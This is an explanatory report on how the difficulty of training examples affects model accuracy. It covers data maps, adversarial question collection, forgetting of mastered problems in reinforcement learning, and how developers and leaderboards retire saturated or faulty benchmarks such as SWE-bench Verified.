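Training on the ambiguous third produced higher accuracy on the older test than training on the full dataset. The lead was 1.6 points, or only about seven of the test's 424 questions, but the same pattern appeared on larger tests. In a task that involves judging whether a sentence answers a question, training on the ambiguous third raised accuracy from 81.7% to 83.9% on 5,324 questions with distracting text added.

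These results support training on difficult examples, but they don't show how performance on easy questions changed, because each score is an average over a whole test. WinoGrande's own evaluation is also harder than the older test because its builders used AFLite to remove predictable questions.

Models needed some easy examples to learn at all. When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the training set to the most ambiguous 17% or less, accuracy stayed at chance even after they restarted training several times. Models did learn from random subsets of the same size, except at 1%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy-to-learn examples restored learning. On WinoGrande itself, the resulting model beat one trained on a random 17%, but it did no better on the older test. Adding many more easy examples lowered accuracy again.

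### Hard examples and wrong labels

As in filtered benchmarks, some of the hardest examples may have wrong labels. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, choosing ones that had been easy to learn, and retrained the model, whose confidence on those examples fell. The team then used confidence to flag suspicious examples in the original data and relabelled a sample by hand. Of the flagged WinoGrande examples, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous to people, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, the sentence-pair test from the filtering experiments, the figures were 76% and 4%.

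The effect of such errors seems to vary with the model. RoBERTa-large scored 91.8% on SNLI after training on the hard-to-learn third, almost the same as with all the data. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated the comparison with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model. It scored 58.6% with the hard-to-learn third, 82.9% with the easy third and 88.9% with the ambiguous third. They found several wrong labels among the hard examples and suspected that these partly explained the low score. A fall in accuracy after training on "hard" data can therefore be due mostly to wrong labels rather than difficulty.

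One way to separate the two is to use data with no labelling errors. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (İnce, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) used computer-generated datasets for its main tasks, so the answers are correct by construction. One of them, COGS, requires a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas, and its test combines familiar words and structures in new ways. With the paper's best-performing measure of confidence, models trained on the hard-to-learn third averaged 53.5% on COGS, compared with 42.5% for the full dataset, 18.7% for a random third, 3.3% for the ambiguous third and zero for the easy third. On the other main dataset, CFQ, the hard third also beat the other thirds but scored slightly below the full dataset.

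The COGS averages come from three runs, with standard deviations of about seven points for both the hard third and the full dataset. The hard third's lead over the full dataset is therefore uncertain, but its lead over the easy third is clear. Clean labels may explain why hard examples did so much better than ambiguous ones here, but İnce and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, without the knowledge that pretraining had given RoBERTa. Their tests measured performance on new and often longer combinations, which are nearly the opposite of the easy inputs that the worry concerns.

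Researchers can also draw data maps for held-out questions, by recording a model's predictions on them after each epoch without training on them. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, developed a related measure that needs only the finished model. It compares the probability that a model gives to the correct answer after reading the question, *p*, with the probability, *q*, from a second model trained without seeing any questions:

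PVI = log₂ *p* − log₂ *q*.

If *q* is one in three and *p* is 0.9, the question's PVI, or pointwise V-information, is about 1.4 bits. If *p* is only 0.1, the PVI is about −1.7 bits, and the question counts as hard. The measure again turned up labelling errors when applied to a test of grammar. One of the ten hardest questions was "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical. Measures like these could help benchmark builders sort questions by difficulty and check the hardest ones before using them.

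### Training on questions written to fool a model

Another way to get hard training data is to pay people to write questions that a model gets wrong. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either normally or with a bonus for each question that a model answered incorrectly. All groups worked from the same passages, and the team trained models on equal numbers of questions of each type.

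The table gives RoBERTa's results when the workers tried to fool BERT, an earlier language model. Each figure is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, and BioASQ's are biomedical. DROP's questions often require arithmetic, and its builders also kept only questions that fooled a model.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | SQuAD | BioASQ | DROP |
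|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 60.0 | 35.6 | 34.1 |
| Random sample from the workers trying to fool BERT | 21.3 | 65.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| Written normally | 12.8 | 66.4 | 41.3 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests, including DROP, and usually worsened them on others. When the team trained BERT instead, normal questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six of them. The random sample provided nearly all the benefit on the adversarial test with much less loss on SQuAD and BioASQ, so most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that had fooled the model.

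Developers would normally add hard examples to existing data instead of replacing it. Kaushik and colleagues also tested this, using 23,100 ordinary questions from an earlier dataset as the existing data. Accuracy on that dataset's own test hardly changed. On SQuAD, which has a related kind of question, RoBERTa scored 61.9% when trained on the ordinary questions alone, 58.2% after the team added questions that had fooled BERT, and 66.6% after they added normally written ones instead.

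This is good evidence that training a model on questions chosen because a model failed them can make it worse on other questions, because workers were randomly assigned to write adversarial or normal questions. It's weaker evidence about difficulty itself, because the bonus also changed the subject matter. In held-out samples of equal size, 148 of the normal questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask for them. A model trained on the adversarial set therefore saw fewer examples of a common, easy type of question.

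Repeating the process can correct some of this imbalance. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reported that training on three rounds of adversarial data improved results on existing tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds on the same task, retraining the model after each one so workers had to look for new weaknesses. Separate groups wrote examples without a model or against a model that never changed.

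The final test used nearly 1,000 examples that experts had written without consulting a model. Normal data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, then its benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the changing adversarial data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on normal data. This implies that the normal-data model reached about 79%. The adversarial examples used more varied words and sentence structures, which may explain why they became more useful as they accumulated.

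The test used the same ten passages as the training data. On two outside tests, training on any of the three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy. Many rounds of collection thus avoided the harm that Kaushik and colleagues had found but produced no wider benefit. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a normal one, so a developer with a small budget for new data could do worse by collecting only adversarial examples.

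### Do gains transfer between easy and hard questions?

None of these experiments measured accuracy separately at each level of difficulty. An influential study that did so asked whether easy examples can improve performance on hard questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models given easy examples, hard examples or none, and tested all of them on hard questions. Their main measure was

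recovered share = (*easy* − *none*) / (*hard* − *none*),

where each term is accuracy on hard questions. If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the recovered share is 80%. Across four datasets it was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge that the model already has.

In terms of the multitask model, this suggests that easy and hard questions can be complements. But the claim about benchmarks concerns transfer in the other direction, from hard training to easy questions, which the study did not test. Zhe Yang and colleagues reported evidence for that transfer in a 2024 study, in which training on hard examples made models more consistent on easier problems than training on easy examples did.

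The most detailed test of both directions is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies mostly divided questions into two or three levels, often by school grade or the number of steps in the solution. Kordi and colleagues used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that recorded models' answers to each question on standard tests. For each of six datasets, they used one-parameter IRT to estimate every question's difficulty from the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 models, then divided the questions into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest.

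With so many models, the order of difficulty was very stable. A random quarter of them gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998. But the order often disagreed with human ratings. For example, one question in the hardest bin was written for eight- or nine-year-olds and asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving.

The team then fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bins and subtracted its accuracy before fine-tuning. A positive number means training on one difficulty level raised accuracy at another, and a negative number means it lowered it.

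Training helped most on bins close in difficulty to the training bin. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on neighbouring easy bins, but the gains faded quickly from the middle of the scale onwards. On BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, training that model on the hardest bins lowered its accuracy on easy questions. The pattern was less clear on other datasets. Training on one bin of ARC, a test of school science, made almost no difference to accuracy on the others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between bins, but the Llama models showed little.

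The BBH result is the closest match in these experiments to the trade-off in the claim, because training on questions that are hard for models damaged performance on questions that are easy for them. It also shows that M*ₑₕ*, the effect on easy items of rewarding hard ones, could be negative if the reward led developers to train this way. This can't be treated as a general law, because results elsewhere were mixed. For most datasets, the experiments showed only that training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones.

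Labelling errors probably don't explain the pattern. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins and found only five wrong labels in the GSM8K bin, less than 4% of it. The small bins are a bigger problem. Each ARC bin has 117 questions, so if a model gets 97% of the easiest ones right, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The experiment could therefore miss a fall from 97% to 95%, which would mean two-thirds more errors. The team also trained on one bin at a time, while a developer would usually mix several difficulty levels.

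Differences in method may explain part of the conflict with Hase and colleagues. Some of the earlier experiments only placed examples in the model's prompt or trained a small classifier on top of it, which leaves the model's existing abilities intact, while Kordi and colleagues updated all the parameters. Their own explanation emphasizes how the studies measured difficulty. A set of questions that people call easy can include many that are hard for models, so a model trained on that set learns from both easy and hard questions.

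### The amount and variety of training data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the amount of data matters as well. They generated arithmetic word problems whose difficulty depends on the number of operations, and first trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations. They then fine-tuned copies of it, each on problems of a single difficulty, and tested them on problems with 2 to 20 operations.

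Training on relatively easy problems improved accuracy on easy ones and reduced it on hard ones. When the training problems were very hard and too few, accuracy fell at every level, including on easy problems the model had already learned. Liu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since the model had fitted its training examples without learning a method that worked on new ones. With more data, training on harder problems began to improve accuracy on hard tests. The best training difficulty rose with the amount of data and was also higher for stronger starting models.

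This could reconcile many of the earlier results. It also suggests that training on hard problems is less risky for a company with a strong model and plenty of such problems than for a small laboratory. However, the test had only 50 problems at each level, too few to detect small changes in reliability.

Studies of other training methods and tasks also favour a mixture. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on hard photographs from ImageNet improved its accuracy on ImageNet by 7.08% but reduced it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows similar objects in drawings, sculptures and other styles. Training on photographs of medium difficulty improved accuracy on ImageNet without lowering it on ImageNet-R. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examined on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's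 assessment of them. Models trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied set.

### From training data to benchmarks

A hard benchmark would cause the damage seen in these experiments only if it led developers to train mostly on hard examples. Liu and colleagues point to two 2025 projects, s1 and LIMO, that removed problems the starting model could already solve. But developers may discard easy problems because a model learns little from what it has already mastered, a reason that would apply whatever the benchmarks contained.

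Kordi and colleagues warn that a good score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination or Humanity's Last Exam provides little information about a model's performance on easier questions, because training on hard questions may not help with easy ones. This is a reason to keep testing models on easy questions, but it doesn't show that hard benchmarks make models worse at them.

The more plausible link is the choice between training mixtures, which developers often make by comparing scores. The benchmark in the earlier worked example has 20% easy items and 60% hard ones. Suppose a model gets 97% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right. A mostly hard mixture would change these figures to 95% and 40%, and a varied mixture would change them to 98% and 36%, with accuracy on medium items unchanged in both cases. The hard mixture raises the benchmark score by 5.6 points and the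 varied one by 3.8, so the developer picks the hard one. On the users' inputs, 90% of which are easy, the hard mixture lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, while the varied one would have raised it by 1 point.

None of these studies tested that choice. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model on different mixtures, selecting the best copy on a hard benchmark and the best on a varied one, and comparing their error rates on new easy questions. This would test the response and trade-off steps together, but only for developers who follow the scores as closely as the experimenters do. The experiment would also have to include reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts and may forget easy problems to a different extent than in supervised training.

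## Reinforcement learning experiments: training on hard problems and forgetting easy ones

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns at least a little from every example, even those it could already answer. In RLVR, it learns by comparing its successes with its failures, so it learns nothing from problems it always solves. This gives developers a reason unrelated to benchmarks to drop easy problems from training.

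### How a group of attempts becomes a learning signal

Many RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. With eight attempts, the advantages are:

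| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none failed |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 0 | none succeeded | 0 |

If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, give the chance that a group of *G* attempts produces any signal as

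1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*,

where *p* is the model's chance of success on each attempt. With eight attempts, this is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 22% for one it solves 97% of the time and 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. A model that fails a problem 3% of the time therefore learns nothing from it on nearly four visits out of five. It can still get worse at the problem, because training on other problems keeps changing the weights that it uses for all of them.

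### Why training recipes drop mastered problems

Groups of attempts that are all correct or all wrong provide no training signal, so they waste computing time and leave fewer useful problems in each batch. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of all-correct groups kept rising during training. Its recipe discards both kinds of group and draws extra problems until the batch is full. Training reached the same performance faster with this recipe. A nearly solved problem stays in the batch if any of its attempts fails.

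Some later recipes are stricter than DAPO's. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on problems where at least half the attempts were wrong, and permanently removes any problem that the model solves more than 80% of the time. With eight attempts per visit, a problem that the model solves 97% of the time would meet the first condition about once in 20,000 visits. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes even DAPO's rule for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems.

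In the largest published test of such a rule, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently removed problems from training once a model solved them at least 90% of the time, reasoning that problems usually stay easy once they become easy. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's projected performance ceiling on 1,000 held-out problems. The team then used the rule in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours and another on a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout.

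This is evidence that dropping mastered problems does not cause serious damage. But the held-out score was an average, so gains on harder problems could have hidden a few extra errors on the easiest ones. The rule's benefit is also uncertain, because removing one component from the finished recipe usually left the ceiling about the same.

### Checking mastered problems again

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models keep what they have mastered. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images and text, on problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. They counted a problem as mastered when all eight attempts succeeded, and called the movement of problems into and out of that group *correct-set turnover*. In 269 of 1,275 later checks on mastered problems (21%), the model gave a mix of right and wrong answers.

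Some of this apparent forgetting could be luck. If a model's success rate on a problem stayed at 97%, it would still miss at least one of eight attempts, and so fail a later check, 22% of the time. The 1,275 checks also include repeat checks of the same problems, so 21% is not the share of mastered problems that the model forgot.

Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from the same saved model, they returned the same set of already mastered problems to training either immediately or after 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind the one that reviewed the problems immediately. Part of that gap may exist because the immediate review improved the model, rather than because the delay harmed it.

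Their remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of mastered problems. Every fifth training step, it replaces a tenth of the batch with problems from the queue, and the model attempts them again. A problem leaves the queue if every attempt succeeds and goes to the back if any attempt fails. Review problems made up about 2% of the training problems and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.25% to 64.06%. Three more runs with ReMind scored between 64.16% and 64.21%, but the team reported only one run of ordinary GRPO for comparison.

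Much of this gain was possible without identifying mastered problems. When the team spent the same 2% on problems chosen at random from all those the model had already seen, average accuracy reached 62.92%, about 70% of the way from ordinary GRPO to ReMind. Raising the share of review to 10% did not help, and average accuracy was 62.83%.

The most useful evidence on the worry about easy inputs comes from 700 validation problems, which the team sorted into seven groups by the starting model's accuracy over 64 attempts. The table shows average accuracy for five of these groups.

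| Starting model's accuracy | Problems | Before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with ReMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.7% | 63.0% | 68.9% |
| Above zero, up to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Zero | 240 | 0% | 10.1% | 9.6% |

In this experiment, training on hard problems with ordinary RLVR hardly changed accuracy on the easiest group, whose error rate went from 1.9% to 2.2%. Chance could explain an increase that small, because some problems will have got into the easiest group through lucky attempts. But the error rate didn't fall either, even though accuracy on the 50–70% group rose by 24 points.

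### Forgetting on a fixed set of problems

An average can rise while a model loses many of its earlier gains. To measure this, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, track a model's success rate on each problem throughout training. The *attained gain* is the best rate so far minus the starting rate, and the *unrecovered loss* is the best rate so far minus the current one. Averaged over all problems,

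net improvement = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

GRPO raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on competition mathematics from 23.7% to 34.4%. This net improvement of 10.7 points was 28.2 points of attained gain minus 17.5 points of unrecovered loss.

Sampling noise can make a model seem to forget here too, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually higher than the true value. Shen and colleagues corrected for this by using half of the attempts to choose a problem's best checkpoint and the other half to measure its success rate there. The correction tends to understate forgetting, so the losses they found are unlikely to be noise alone.

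To find out what causes the losses, they saved the successful solutions from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the loss was 7.9 points in the original order and 3.6 when shuffled. The problems and solutions a model learns from change as the model changes during reinforcement learning, and learning the later ones seems to erase some of the earlier ones. The pattern remained when they included solutions from groups in which every attempt was correct, so the lack of training signal from mastered problems cannot be the only cause.

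*Replay*, which stores earlier correct solutions and trains on some of them alongside new attempts, reduced forgetting. It cut the unrecovered loss in seven of eight combinations of model and task. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and final accuracy rose to 41.3%.

When the team grouped problems by Qwen2.5-3B's success rate before training, the largest losses were on hard problems rather than easy ones. In logic, they were on puzzles the model had never solved, and in mathematics and programming, they were on problems it had solved 10–25% of the time. This matches Qin and colleagues' finding that review helped most on problems of middling difficulty. A developer who watched only a competition mathematics benchmark would still have a reason to use replay, because it raises that score too. Hard benchmarks therefore do not discourage every remedy for forgetting, though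 they may give developers little reason to preserve performance on problems that models already solve 97% of the time.

### Training only on hard problems

The experiments so far used problems that varied in difficulty for the model being trained. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains only on hard problems. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics. After training one copy of the model on all 7,500, they discarded the problems it never solved and sorted the rest by its success rate over 64 attempts. They then trained new copies on subsets of different difficulty.

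The table gives pass@128 (the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds) after 512 training steps. All three tests consist mainly of mathematics and science problems.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.77% | 53.91% | 94.31% |
| All | 67.87% | 48.83% | 93.24% |
| Hard only | 69.87% | 52.98% | 94.51% |
| Easy only | 66.38% | 49.18% | 92.47% |

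Hard-only training did better than the other two kinds on every test. It also beat the starting model on two of them, though its 0.2-point lead on MATH-500 is only one question in 500. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, hard-only training again beat training on all the problems, but it did worse than the starting model on two tests. Each condition had a single run, so the small differences are uncertain.

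These results count against the idea that any concentration on hard problems makes a model worse at everything else. However, pass@128 barely measures consistency. A model that solves a problem on only 10% of attempts has a pass@128 above 99.999%, so its success rate could fall from 97% to 10% without visibly affecting the score.

When Nguyen and colleagues extended hard-only training from 512 steps to 2,048, average accuracy on MATH-500 declined, which they attribute to the model gradually forgetting easier problems. Pass@128 over whole tests also fell, but it kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved.

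A smaller, more controlled experiment with images of handwritten digits showed the same effect. The team pretrained a network on a set where some digits were much more common than others, then used GRPO to train it mainly on the rare ones. The share of images it could classify correctly within several attempts rose at first and then fell, while its performance on the common digits steadily worsened.

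Nguyen and colleagues attribute the delay to how little RLVR initially changes a model. They found that a linear approximation around the starting model closely predicted the behaviour of several RLVR-trained models, but failed for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The approximation began to fail during prolonged training on hard problems, when the forgetting also appeared. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because both changes could simply result from longer training.

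### Problems that are too hard

Extremely hard problems can do damage sooner. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on problems it had failed on all 64 attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 46.9% to 31.9%. On Date Understanding, which was much easier for this model, accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 89.5%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same problems fell from 54.9% to 38.9% on Date Understanding. Training a model on problems it cannot solve can thus harm its other abilities, but not always the ones it was best at.

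On such problems, nearly all the signal about correctness comes from rare successes. Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One success in a group of eight then gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model may have overfitted to the few problems it happened to solve.

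Starting with easier versions of the same problems avoided the damage. Each problem began as a multiple-choice question with four options, then had ten options, then became a partly hidden answer for the model to complete, and finally returned to its original form. A problem moved up a level once at least half the attempts at it succeeded. Trained this way, the Qwen model scored 51.7% on the 2024 mathematics examination and the Llama model scored 62.8% on Date Understanding, both above their starting scores. The hard material itself therefore probably did not cause the harm.

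### How reliable are the difficulty labels?

Here too, a model may fail because the question is faulty rather than hard. Of the 8,922 problems that the Qwen model never solved, Chen and colleagues kept only the 958 whose official answer matched the majority of three answers from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Some of the discarded problems had incomplete questions or wrong official answers, but others may have been sound problems that GPT-5.4 got wrong.

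Even with sound questions, a few attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. Chakma and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by labelling MATH problems as hard if the model solved them at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two sets of labels by dividing the number of problems labelled hard in both sets by the number labelled hard in at least one. They estimate that agreement between two independent evaluations of the same model is only 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.90 would take about 242 attempts per problem.

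In 2026, Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao called some problems "unlearnable" because models occasionally solved them yet barely improved with training. A later experiment that year re-examined these problems and found that success on them rose by about 4 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11 points on problems labelled learnable and 38 on easy ones. The number of problems labelled "unlearnable" also depended on the rule used to combine labels from five training runs, with one rule producing 74 and another 228.

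This makes the 64-attempt labels in the hard-only experiment more reliable than the eight-attempt mastery labels behind ReMind. It also means recipes can discard problems by accident. If a developer applied a 90% cut-off to a single group of 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time would have a 14% chance of being permanently removed.

Unstable labels may matter less for training than for research. Chakma and colleagues compared two difficulty rules, one that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and another that removed 27.6%. The resulting models' accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one percentage point, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

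### Would a hard benchmark cause the damage?

The experiments that measured forgetting used models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly mathematical problems. Shen and colleagues expect the same kind of forgetting in larger models, but say that greater capacity may reduce interference between old and new learning. Companies can also mix mathematics with many other kinds of training, which these experiments did not reproduce.

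Benchmarks did not determine which problems the models trained on in any of the experiments. The researchers themselves chose to train only on hard problems, and the recipes drop mastered problems mainly to save computing time. Developers might therefore make the same choices even if every benchmark were full of easy questions.

A benchmark could still influence how long developers train a model. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a developer who tracked only problems the starting model had never solved would have seen pass@128 rise throughout the longer run, a reason to keep training. A developer who tracked average accuracy on MATH-500 would have seen it fall and could have kept an earlier checkpoint. Developers who monitor RLVR with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has few items at some levels of difficulty, could miss such a loss. The comparison of hard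 and varied benchmarks suggested for supervised training could also test this, if researchers used each benchmark to decide when to stop training.

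## The public record: how developers retire, replace and report benchmarks

AI companies choose which problems their models learn from, as researchers did in the training experiments, but they publish little about those choices. They publish far more about benchmark scores, and the organizations that run leaderboards usually explain why they drop a test. These documents are good evidence of which scores companies report, but weaker evidence of what the companies work on, which is the subject of the response step.

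### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, released between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents included results on 190 benchmarks. The team excluded benchmarks that appeared in fewer than five documents, used images, had unclear scoring or lacked recent results. It then added some benchmarks from other sources to cover more types of test, and analysed the resulting set of 60.

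Their saturation index compares the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models with the noise in their scores. For a model with score *s* on *n* questions, the team estimates the noise as

SE(*s*) = √[*s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*].

The ordinary formula divides by *n* rather than √*n*. The team made the change because some of the tests have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the ordinary formula would treat even tiny gaps on them as meaningful. The rest of the calculation is

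*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²]

index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when the two models are level and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. The noise in the difference is about 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The team also worked through four other examples:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index |
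|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team calls high saturation. A benchmark can reach that level before models have solved it, because the formula doesn't require scores near the maximum. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models score only about 79%.

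The count also depends heavily on the decision to use √*n*. With the ordinary formula, the index would be 0.14 for MATH-500 and almost zero for LiveCodeBench. When Akhtar and colleagues checked this, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is more reliable on which benchmarks are most saturated than on how many are saturated.

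As the team points out, models may have solved a saturated test, but whether it counts as solved depends on how many errors a user can accept. On MATH-500, o3 missed 4 questions and Claude Opus 4 missed 9. The difference is too small to rank the two models with confidence, but both still made mistakes.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had a high saturation index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but chance could explain the difference. In a regression on several properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion.

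Akhtar and colleagues found practically no relation between a benchmark's saturation and how often it appeared in developers' reports. If developers worked hardest on the tests they reported most, those tests might be expected to saturate sooner. The finding is only weak evidence against the response step, because the saturation index measures how close the leading models are to one another and gives little information about how fast they all improved.

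### Why evaluators replaced easier tests

In June 2024, the company Hugging Face replaced the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models with downloadable weights. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models showed signs of having trained on benchmark questions or close copies of them, particularly from GSM8K and the factual test TruthfulQA. Some tests were also faulty. The leaderboard's version of GSM8K, for example, cut off an answer when the model wrote a colon, so some capable but wordy models scored zero.

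Most of the replacements were harder. MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options instead of four, replaced MMLU. For mathematics, Hugging Face kept only the hardest of the five levels in the MATH collection. The top model on the new leaderboard averaged 43 points out of 100, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. IFEval, another addition, fits this pattern less well because it tests whether a model follows plain instructions, such as including a certain keyword, which most people would find easy.

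OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified for a different reason. It had released this set of 500 software problems in August 2024, after engineers screened an earlier collection for faulty tasks. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the automatic tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

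OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain problems or their official solutions from memory. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark would partly reflect this exposure, stopped reporting it, and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

So OpenAI's reason for no longer reporting this benchmark was not that it was too easy. The faults were in problems that models often failed, as with the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But OpenAI also stopped reporting results on the other 362 problems, which o3 solved consistently. The faulty tests don't justify dropping those problems, though exposure may. OpenAI said only that it has stopped reporting scores, so it may still run the benchmark privately.

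Not all other companies followed. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the companies' own documents lists a SWE-bench Verified score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. The 95.5% score is hard to reconcile with the audit, because if 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 60 of them. It may have learned the missing requirements in training or guessed them, or the engineers may have judged some of the problems too harshly.

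The quickest turnover has been in the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and LiveCodeBench, all of which AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Hugging Face had replaced MMLU with the harder MMLU-Pro only 19 months earlier.

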